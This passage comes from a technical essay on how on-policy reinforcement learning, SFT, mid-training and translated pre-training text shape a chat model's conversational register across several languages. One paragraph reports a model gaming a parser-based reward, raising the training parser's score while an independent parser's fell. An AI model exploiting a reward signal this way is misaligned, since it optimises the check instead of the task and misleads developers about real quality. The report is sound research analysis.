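So the reward multiplies the probabilities that the model started with. Consider two responses with the same content, one in natural Norwegian ($y_n$) and one in stilted Norwegian ($y_s$):

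$$\frac{p^*(y_n\mid x)}{p^*(y_s\mid x)}=\frac{p_0(y_n\mid x)}{p_0(y_s\mid x)}\;e^{(r_n-r_s)/\beta}$$

A judge that can't tell the natural version from the stilted one gives both the same score, which makes the last factor 1. If the starting model wrote the natural version ten times as often as the stilted one, the trained model will too. This explains how a judge with poor Norwegian can train a model that writes good Norwegian, as long as the judge doesn't prefer bad Norwegian.

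Real training stops well short of this solution, and judges are biased toward some styles. Training with a judge that scores bullet points higher will make them more common, which is probably how talkie came to answer in lists. On-policy training therefore protects a register from errors that don't affect the judge's scores, but it can still shift the register toward styles the judge scores higher.

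### Why it rarely finds a missing register

The formula also shows the method's weakness. If $p_0(y\mid x)$ is zero, no reward can make the response $y$ more likely, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one is nearly as bad, because training can only reward responses that the model generates.

In the Norwegian experiment, each training step used $128\times 8=1{,}024$ responses. If a model behaves in some way with probability $q$, the behaviour appears on average $1{,}024\,q$ times per step. At a probability of 1%, that is about ten times a step, which gives training many examples to reinforce. At one in a million, it is about once in 977 steps, or more than twelve passes through 10,000 prompts at about 78 steps per pass. The judge would then have to score that response higher than the others. Even if it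 did, the response's advantage $A_i$ over seven equally poor ones would be only about 2.5, however much better it was.

SFT has no such wait, because the developer puts the behaviour in the examples. A token with probability one in a million adds 13.8 to the SFT loss the first time it appears, and training starts raising its probability at once. The average on-policy update makes the difference explicit:

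$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)$$

Each response counts in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. Li and colleagues tested the loss $-p$, which has the same weighting. Models learned less with it than with the ordinary SFT loss in Zulu, Yoruba and other languages they had hardly seen.

However, a register consists of many choices, so a reply can be partly casual. Suppose a reply involves 20 choices between casual and bookish wording, and the model chooses the casual option half the time, independently. The chance that all 20 are casual is $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million. But about 13% of replies, or around 135 per step, will have at least 13 casual choices. If a judge scores those higher, training can gradually make the model more casual, even if no reply is casual throughout. On-policy training could thus strengthen a register that a model has half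 learned, but if the model doesn't know the casual words at all, there will be no casual choices to reward.

This also fits the Greek experiment, where the model already wrote the answer line about three times in four and reinforcement learning quickly corrected the omissions. Samuel and colleagues similarly believe that on-policy training preserves fluency but can't suddenly teach it, at least without a reward for fluency.

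Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, tried something close to such a reward for Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. They had a 1.3-billion-parameter model write several continuations of the opening words of a sentence, and scored them with a parser, a program that analyses grammatical structure. An Icelandic continuation with a pronoun in the wrong case, for example, would fail to parse. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer its better continuations over its worse ones. The score also rewarded varied vocabulary, so that the model couldn't score well by repeating simple sentences.

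After one round of training, the share of Norwegian continuations with at least one sentence that the parser accepted rose from 66.5% to 94.5%. The Icelandic share rose from 70.4% to 88.7%, but it rose less when measured with a second parser not used in training, from 75.8% to 80.3%. Excluding ties, native speakers preferred the trained model's text in 80% of Icelandic comparisons and 69% of Danish ones. The starting model already wrote parseable text about two thirds of the time, so there were many good examples to select for training.

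Two other methods, which scored new continuations at every training step, did worse in Icelandic. One of them increased the training parser's acceptance rate by 12.3 percentage points but reduced the independent parser's by 4. The model had learned to produce text that the training parser would accept instead of writing better Icelandic. A reward for conversational wording would probably be even easier to exploit, since no simple program can check whether wording is conversational.

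### English chat models and their formal style

English models have read more conversation than models of other languages, yet their chat versions tend towards a formal style. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested four chat models and two Llama 3 base models. They gave each model the first 500 words or so of human texts, including podcast transcripts, blogs, film scripts and academic writing. They then asked for another 500 words in the same style and compared the result with what the human had written next.

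The chat models wrote dense prose full of nouns, even when continuing speech. The table compares GPT-4o with the human writers.

| Feature | Example | Rate relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "She left, *closing the door*" | 5.3 |
| "That" clauses as subjects | "*That she left* surprised us" | 2.6 |
| Nouns made from verbs or adjectives | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 |
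| Phrases joined by a conjunction | "calm and orderly" | 1.9 |

GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did. The Llama base models stayed much closer to human rates on most features, while the chat versions of the same models departed from those rates in the same direction as GPT-4o. The base models did not write better in every way. For example, one of their texts repeated the name Deborah 308 times. But their grammar shows that they had learned informal English in pre-training, and later training made them use it less.

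Meta hasn't published enough about that training for Reinhart and colleagues to say whether SFT or preference training was responsible. The comparison may also favour the base models, because pre-training teaches a model to continue a text, while a chat model has to treat the text as part of a request.

Later studies mostly had similar results. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test with British English and Czech. They used Biber's scale, which runs from "involved" text, with many words like "I", "you" and verbs of thinking, to "informational" text, with many nouns and long words. Most models moved English texts towards the informational end. The base version of Llama 3.1 imitated the human texts best overall, differing from them about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. Some chat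 models also did well, so fine-tuning doesn't always cause a large shift.

The differences were much larger in Czech, where even the best model's output was about as far from human writing as the worst English output. Most base models couldn't write usable Czech, so the test can't show how much of that gap came from fine-tuning.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, described a situation to seven chat models instead of giving them a text to continue. For spoken conversation, the description covered the speakers and their topics. All seven models wrote conversations that were less involved than real ones, and putting up to three real examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. By the mixture calculation, a few sentences of chat should have brought out a register the model had learned well. The models may have lost some of that register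 in fine-tuning, or they may never have learned to write true transcripts of speech, which are rare on the web and full of false starts. The study tested no base models, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

*The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that eleven models giving advice used words of obligation far less than people do, and attributes this to the formal writing that all such models learn from. That may be right for these words, but it can't fully explain the formal style, because Llama's base and chat versions had the same pre-training and wrote differently.

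Chat models also appear to keep much of their informal English. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models answered fairly formally when the prompt gave no particular setting, but used five to ten times as many contractions when it mentioned a video blog or Reddit. This suggests that fine-tuning had mainly changed the models' default register. It doesn't show that the replies would pass for a person's, because contractions are among the easiest signs of casual English to produce.

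## Adding conversation before fine-tuning

If a model's pre-training text held too little conversation, the obvious remedy is to add some before SFT. A common argument goes further and makes this the only remedy:

1. A register consists of so many words and habits that a model needs a great deal of text to learn it.
2. SFT datasets are small.
3. Training on a small dataset teaches narrow patterns, such as a layout or one writer's tone, which don't carry over to new situations.
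4. Therefore, a model has to learn the conversational register before SFT.

The argument's premises are about the amount of text, but its conclusion is about when in training that text is used. The argument works only if the fine-tuning dataset has to be small, or if a model learns something from conversations in pre-training that it couldn't learn from the same conversations during fine-tuning.

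### How much text a register takes

Suppose speakers use a certain casual expression once in every million words of conversation. LIMA's 1,000 examples come to about 560,000 words. A set of real conversations that size would contain the expression 0.56 times on average. If its occurrences are independent, the chance that it never appears is $e^{-0.56}$, or 57%. With 10 million words, the chance falls to $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000. A language has thousands of expressions this rare, and a set the size of LIMA's would leave most of them out.

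One exposure is probably not enough either. In the Swedish experiments described earlier, Llama 3 learned natural wording much more slowly than grammar. The first premise therefore looks right for a model that has to learn a register from scratch, but it is weaker for a model that was already trained on casual expressions in novels, quotations and comments, and only has to use them more.

But 10 million words contain the expression about ten times whether the model reads them in pre-training or in SFT.

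### Fine-tuning and pre-training compared by dose

SFT datasets are often small, but the developers of Nile-Chat, an Egyptian model, used 1.85 million examples. Many developers now also add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and SFT. *OctoThinker* (2025) loosely defines it as a stage that needs less data and computation than pre-training but more than the training that follows, and that considerably changes the mix of data. The term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

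Three recent projects added widely varying amounts of conversation before fine-tuning. In *Claire*, Louradour, Hunter and colleagues (2024) continued pre-training two models on French dialogue. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) made GaMS3, a Slovene chat model. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes models built largely for coding, though their mid-training included a lot of chat.

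| Training text | Stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | SFT | 0.75 million tokens |
| Claire, free conversation only | Continued pre-training | 2.2 million words |
| GaMS3, example prompts and responses | SFT | 196,189 examples, or some 150 million tokens if they are as long as LIMA's |
| Claire, all dialogue | Continued pre-training | 160 million words |
| Basque model, plain text | Continued pre-training | 3.5 billion tokens |
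| Laguna, general chat | Mid-training | About 18 billion tokens |
| GaMS3, plain text and other data | Continued pre-training | About 134 billion tokens |

By this estimate, the SFT data for GaMS3 contains about 50 times as much text as Claire's free conversation. Laguna's mid-training contains 24,000 times as many tokens of chat as LIMA. (It counts question answering and writing tasks as chat, so much of this won't be casual.)

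The methods overlap too. Louradour and colleagues used LoRA, which is usually associated with fine-tuning, for what they call continued pre-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a mid-training stage filled with datasets made for later training, already formatted in the chat template. SFT doesn't always use a lower learning rate either. Vreš and colleagues used the same peak rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, in all five stages of GaMS3. The stages differ mainly in how much text they use, what that text contains, and when the model is trained on it.

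Adding conversation before fine-tuning doesn't increase the supply of real conversation, which is a harder limit than the size of SFT sets. The Claire project assembled only 2.2 million words of free conversation in French, even though the language has hundreds of millions of speakers and researchers have long recorded them.

### Why small datasets teach narrow patterns

Good evidence supports the third premise. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a team at DatologyAI pre-trained models with a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned each one on 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. After about five passes through such a dataset, the model started to memorise its examples, and its loss on unseen text from the same field began to rise.

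The team then tried mixing the same data into pre-training as well. If a share $\delta$ of the $T$ pre-training tokens comes from a dataset of $|D|$ tokens, the model goes through that dataset $E$ times:

$$E=\frac{T\,\delta}{|D|}$$

With a 5% share, the model went through the music about 33 times before fine-tuning, yet it overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model that was seeing the music for the first time. The team explains this by saying that the general text in every batch prevents the model from memorising the music.

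If so, mixing general text into fine-tuning should help as well. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that it does, and that it lowers the loss on the target data itself. A developer can therefore make SFT less narrow without moving the examples to an earlier stage. But mixing doesn't seem to fully replace early exposure, which the DatologyAI team found still helped at every level of mixing they tried.

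They advise using specialised data "as early in training as possible", except for small datasets, which did better when added late in pre-training. Casual conversation datasets would usually be small enough to fall under this exception. Claire's free conversation is perhaps 3 million tokens, so a 200-billion-token run would have to repeat it nearly 70 times for it to make up even 0.1% of the training tokens.

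### The same data, earlier or later

The table shows how much the DatologyAI team gained by including each dataset in pre-training as well as fine-tuning. The last column shows how far this early exposure closed the gap between the one-billion-parameter model and a three-billion-parameter model.

| Dataset | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pre-training tokens | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
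| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The 2% difference in loss was nearly as useful here as tripling the size of the model. The gains from early exposure were smallest for chemistry, which the team considers closest to ordinary web text. By the same logic, early exposure to casual talk should help most in a language whose web pages are nearly all news. Still, fine-tuning alone got within about 2% of the best loss, which suggests that a model can learn such material late.

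In these experiments, the models trained on the data early also trained on it more times in total, so the comparison changes both timing and amount. The extra repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the team continued fine-tuning for as long as it helped, and further passes made the other models worse.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, varied the timing of music data in training while holding its amount fixed. They pre-trained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text and gave each one a single pass through a music dataset of 30, 150 or 300 million tokens. They put a fraction $\lambda$ of the dataset into pre-training and the remaining $1-\lambda$ into a separate stage afterwards, with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Finally, they fine-tuned every model on chemistry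 to measure how much music it forgot.

Before training on chemistry, the models trained on all the music in the separate stage predicted it best, and each increase in the share of music used earlier raised the loss. After training on chemistry, the order reversed, and models with a larger early share had retained more of what they learned. This pattern held for all three dataset sizes.

If a developer's last step is training on conversation, this result contradicts the argument's conclusion, because the same tokens helped more at the end. This is unsurprising, since a model tends to be best at what it was trained on most recently. The result supports early exposure when other training follows. That is common for models that learn casual Swedish or Egyptian Arabic and then go through SFT on formal or translated examples, and the losses reported in earlier sections suggest a real risk that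 this SFT will weaken their casual language.

When Feng and colleagues didn't hold the amount fixed, early exposure also helped models retain instruction data from a collection called FLAN through later training on chemistry or music. But they measured loss and didn't test the models in conversation. Supporting the fourth step of the argument would require running the fixed-amount experiment with chat data, which nobody seems to have done.

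### Instructions and chat in mid-training

The closest thing to a test with chat data gave a null result. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) pre-trained models of up to a billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, adding different specialised data partway through. They then fine-tuned each model on a target dataset and measured its loss on held-out examples. The results below are for the largest model, averaged over five random seeds.

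| Data mixed into mid-training | Loss on Python code | Loss on LIMA |
|---|---|---|
| General web text only | 2.174 | 3.316 |
| Code (20%) | 1.888 | 3.315 |
| Mathematics (12%) | 2.175 | 3.310 |
| FLAN instructions (5%) | 2.174 | 3.316 |
| General knowledge and dialogue (20%) | 2.174 | 3.315 |

Earlier exposure to code made the correct tokens of a Python program about 33% more probable on average ($e^{0.286}\approx1.33$), while earlier exposure to instructions made the tokens of LIMA's responses about 0.1% more probable. Mathematics helped slightly more than dialogue did, which suggests that none of the differences in the last column matters much.

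Liu and colleagues found that mid-training helps when its data resembles the target more closely than the general text does. English web pages already contain a lot of text like LIMA's, so mid-training had little to add. FLAN is also a poor stand-in for conversation, because it consists largely of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. In a language whose general text is law and news, real conversation might be as far from that text as code is from English web pages, and adding it could then make a difference like the one in the code column. This is a prediction from their result, and their tests covered only English.

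They varied the timing only for code. A mixture with 80% code gave the lowest loss when it started early, but when it started after 105 billion tokens it did worse than a mixture with 10%, so raising the share of code didn't make up for starting late. They also compared early mixing with continued pre-training, using a model with 160 million parameters. Training on 20% code from an early point led to a loss of 2.134 after about 23 billion tokens of code, while a late switch to pure code led to a loss of 2.219 after about 45 billion. It is unclear whether the lower loss came from the early start or from the general text around the code.

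Other studies add instructions or dialogue earlier for different purposes:

- In *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024), Cheng and colleagues attached synthetic questions and answers to ordinary pre-training documents. Liu and colleagues cite it among the evidence that such data improves later fine-tuning.
- In *MIND* (2024), Akter and colleagues had a language model rewrite mathematical web pages as conversations, in order to improve reasoning.
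- *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) compares reasoning data in pre-training with reasoning data in SFT. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, including it in pre-training worked better than adding it only in fine-tuning.

None of these shows that a model talks more naturally. A dialogue about fractions can teach a model to reason in steps even if students don't talk that way.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) shows why developers add such data anyway. It compares two training runs that continued from the same checkpoint and differed only in that one mixture contained 7% instruction data. The model trained on that mixture scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gained similar amounts in mathematics and coding. Some of the improvement may come from practice at answering questions in the format tests use.

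This practice also makes recent base models poor subjects for studying what SFT can do. A base model from 2026 may have been trained on billions of tokens of prompts and responses before the stage called fine-tuning. If it then learns to chat from 1,000 examples, they may only have brought out an ability it already had.

### Claire: French conversation without chat tuning

The Claire project aimed to teach a model the conversational register before any SFT. For *The Claire French Dialogue Dataset*, Hunter, Louradour and colleagues (2023) gathered transcripts of interviews, meetings, telephone calls and chats, along with stage plays. They expected a model trained on real interaction to be a better starting point for fine-tuning. Parliamentary debates made up 135 million of the 160 million words, so the researchers undersampled them and heavily oversampled the free conversations.

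Louradour and colleagues trained two base models, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, on this collection. At the speed they report, the Falcon version was trained on roughly 350 to 400 million tokens in 50 hours on a single processor. It learned the manner of conversation. Asked where to find ceps, a kind of mushroom, it replied that people generally find them a little before All Saints' Day. It then wrote the other speaker's next question and answered that too, and within a few lines one of the speakers said he was a mushroom.

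The French is casual and the speakers take turns, but the first reply gives a time instead of a place. The model also writes both sides of the conversation, which Louradour and colleagues intended because they were building base models. Their result shows that even plenty of dialogue in the target language doesn't make a chat model, because a transcript doesn't indicate which speaker the model is supposed to be.

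People also compared the new models with the originals for interaction, fluency and relevance. In the first round, with prompts about French culture, the dialogue-trained Falcon was clearly better than the original. The second round added casual prompts, such as a question about hobbies. The original Falcon did better on these, so the two models came out roughly level. If the original had lacked a casual register and dialogue training had supplied it, the casual prompts should have shown the largest improvement.

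Falcon may already have learned enough casual French from the web. The evaluators also tended to mark down replies with too many hesitations and false starts, which are common in real speech and therefore in the training data. Each round used only ten prompts, so the reversal may be partly due to chance in the choice of prompts. The effect on Mistral was clearer. Before the dialogue training, it often drifted into English or computer code, and afterwards it stopped. Training on any French text, conversational or not, could have had the same effect.

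The project's central idea was that training on dialogue would improve results after fine-tuning. *LLM4All WP3*, a presentation by Hunter, Louradour and colleagues (2024), gives first results from fine-tuning on summaries of French political debates. Scored on word overlap with human summaries, the dialogue-trained version of Mistral got 0.21 and plain Mistral 0.26 in one comparison, and both got 0.38 in another. Summarising a debate requires following a conversation but not taking part in one, so these results don't settle whether dialogue training helps a fine-tuned model converse. Fine-tuning Claire and the original models on the same set of French chats would be a much better test and would take few resources.

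### A current pipeline for Slovene

Vreš and colleagues combined these stages to build GaMS3. They started from the 12-billion-parameter base version of Google's Gemma 3 and continued its pre-training in three steps. The first used 12.8 billion tokens of matching English and Slovene text to connect the two languages. The second used 101 billion tokens in Slovene, English, Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian, and the third used 20 billion tokens of selected material with longer documents.

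The Slovene sources include university theses, laws, medical texts, news, web pages, and old newspapers and books from the national library. None of the named sources is mainly conversation. But the third step included 1.55 billion tokens of prompts and responses translated from English, about 2,000 times as much text as LIMA.

SFT followed in two stages. The first used 107,604 examples covering question answering, writing, mathematics and code. The second used 88,585 examples to make the model better at conversation. Most of these were prompts that real people had typed into English-language chatbots, paired with new responses from Alibaba's Qwen3. An earlier GaMS model translated them into Slovene. After training on the translations, the model often called itself Qwen, so the developers rewrote 694 conversations. It also answered English prompts in Slovene until they added some 20,000 English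 examples.

Adapting a model to a language with few speakers clearly improves its replies in that language. By January 2026, GaMS3 had won 61% of its decided votes in a public arena where Slovene users compare anonymous replies. Google's chat version of the same network had won 43%, and GPT-4o, a much larger model that was no longer new, had won 59%.

Two older versions of GaMS-9B had the same pre-training and continued pre-training and differed only in their SFT data. The version that used the translated chats ranked among the best models in the arena, while the other ranked among the worst. Changing the SFT data therefore made a large difference to the ranking, however much Slovene conversation the shared base had learned. But the votes reflect how helpful and well laid out the replies are as well as how they sound, so this doesn't show that SFT taught a register.

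That better 9B version also had a slightly higher win rate than GaMS3, at 64%, although its continued pre-training used only about a ninth as much text. Vreš and colleagues attribute this to GaMS3's Slovene, which reads a little more like machine translation. They suspect that both the chat data and the translated text in continued pre-training contributed. With only 95 votes for GaMS3, the three-point difference could easily be chance. But the older 9B model had learned from the same kind of translated chats, so if its Slovene is more natural, the translated text in the earlier training stages is the more likely cause.

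### Filling the gap with translated text

Translation can produce almost unlimited pre-training text. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages, for a total of 4.8 trillion tokens. They trained identical models with about 2 billion parameters on either translated text or HPLT's native web text, and tested them on standard benchmarks in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. After 28 billion tokens, the models trained on translations scored as well as the native-text models did after 100 billion. When both had trained on 100 billion, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher.

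The English source was carefully filtered and the native text less so. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this difference alone might explain the gain. Many of the benchmarks are translations from English, which may also favour a model trained on translated text.

Volunteers compared the fluency of continuations from models trained on native text and models trained on translated text. They more often preferred the native-text models in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translated-text models in Norwegian Bokmål. There were 482 judgements, half of them for Swedish and 20 for Spanish, so the result for any one language could easily change. An AI judge found no disadvantage for translated text, which is a further reason not to rely on such judges for naturalness. On a Norwegian test of completing idioms, the native-text models scored higher throughout training.

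A larger quantity of translated text can still be better than a small quantity of native text. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, reversed the usual direction and trained small models on English translated from 24 languages. Their perplexity on real English web text shows what the translations cost:

| Training text | 100 megabytes | 1 gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
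| Native English | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| English translated from Swedish, the best of the 24 | 38.2 | 21.0 |

Models trained on native text did clearly better than models trained on the same amount of translated text, but a gigabyte of translated text worked better than 100 megabytes of native text. The comparison somewhat favors the native models, because their training and test text came from the same collection. Translated text is also probably a bigger problem for small languages than this comparison suggests, since machines translate into English better than into Faroese.

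More text helps a model learn a missing register only if the text contains that register. Idahl and colleagues warn that their English source favours factual and formal writing over everyday speech. Translating it into Faroese would greatly enlarge a small collection of formal Faroese. Translating English chats instead would add questions, answers and turns, but a model can largely carry those over from English anyway. The translated chats would still contain few or none of the expressions that Faroese speakers use with each other and that no English sentence would prompt a translator to choose.

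Synthetic conversations written directly in the language have a similar limit, because a model can't use expressions it doesn't know. They are more promising when a large commercial model already writes natural conversation in the language and the aim is to teach a smaller one. For languages in which no model can write casually, readers' comments like those the Luxembourgish team set aside are probably more useful per word than any translation. A developer could mix them into the last part of continued pre-training and use some again in SFT, an approach roughly in line with the results of the music and code experiments.
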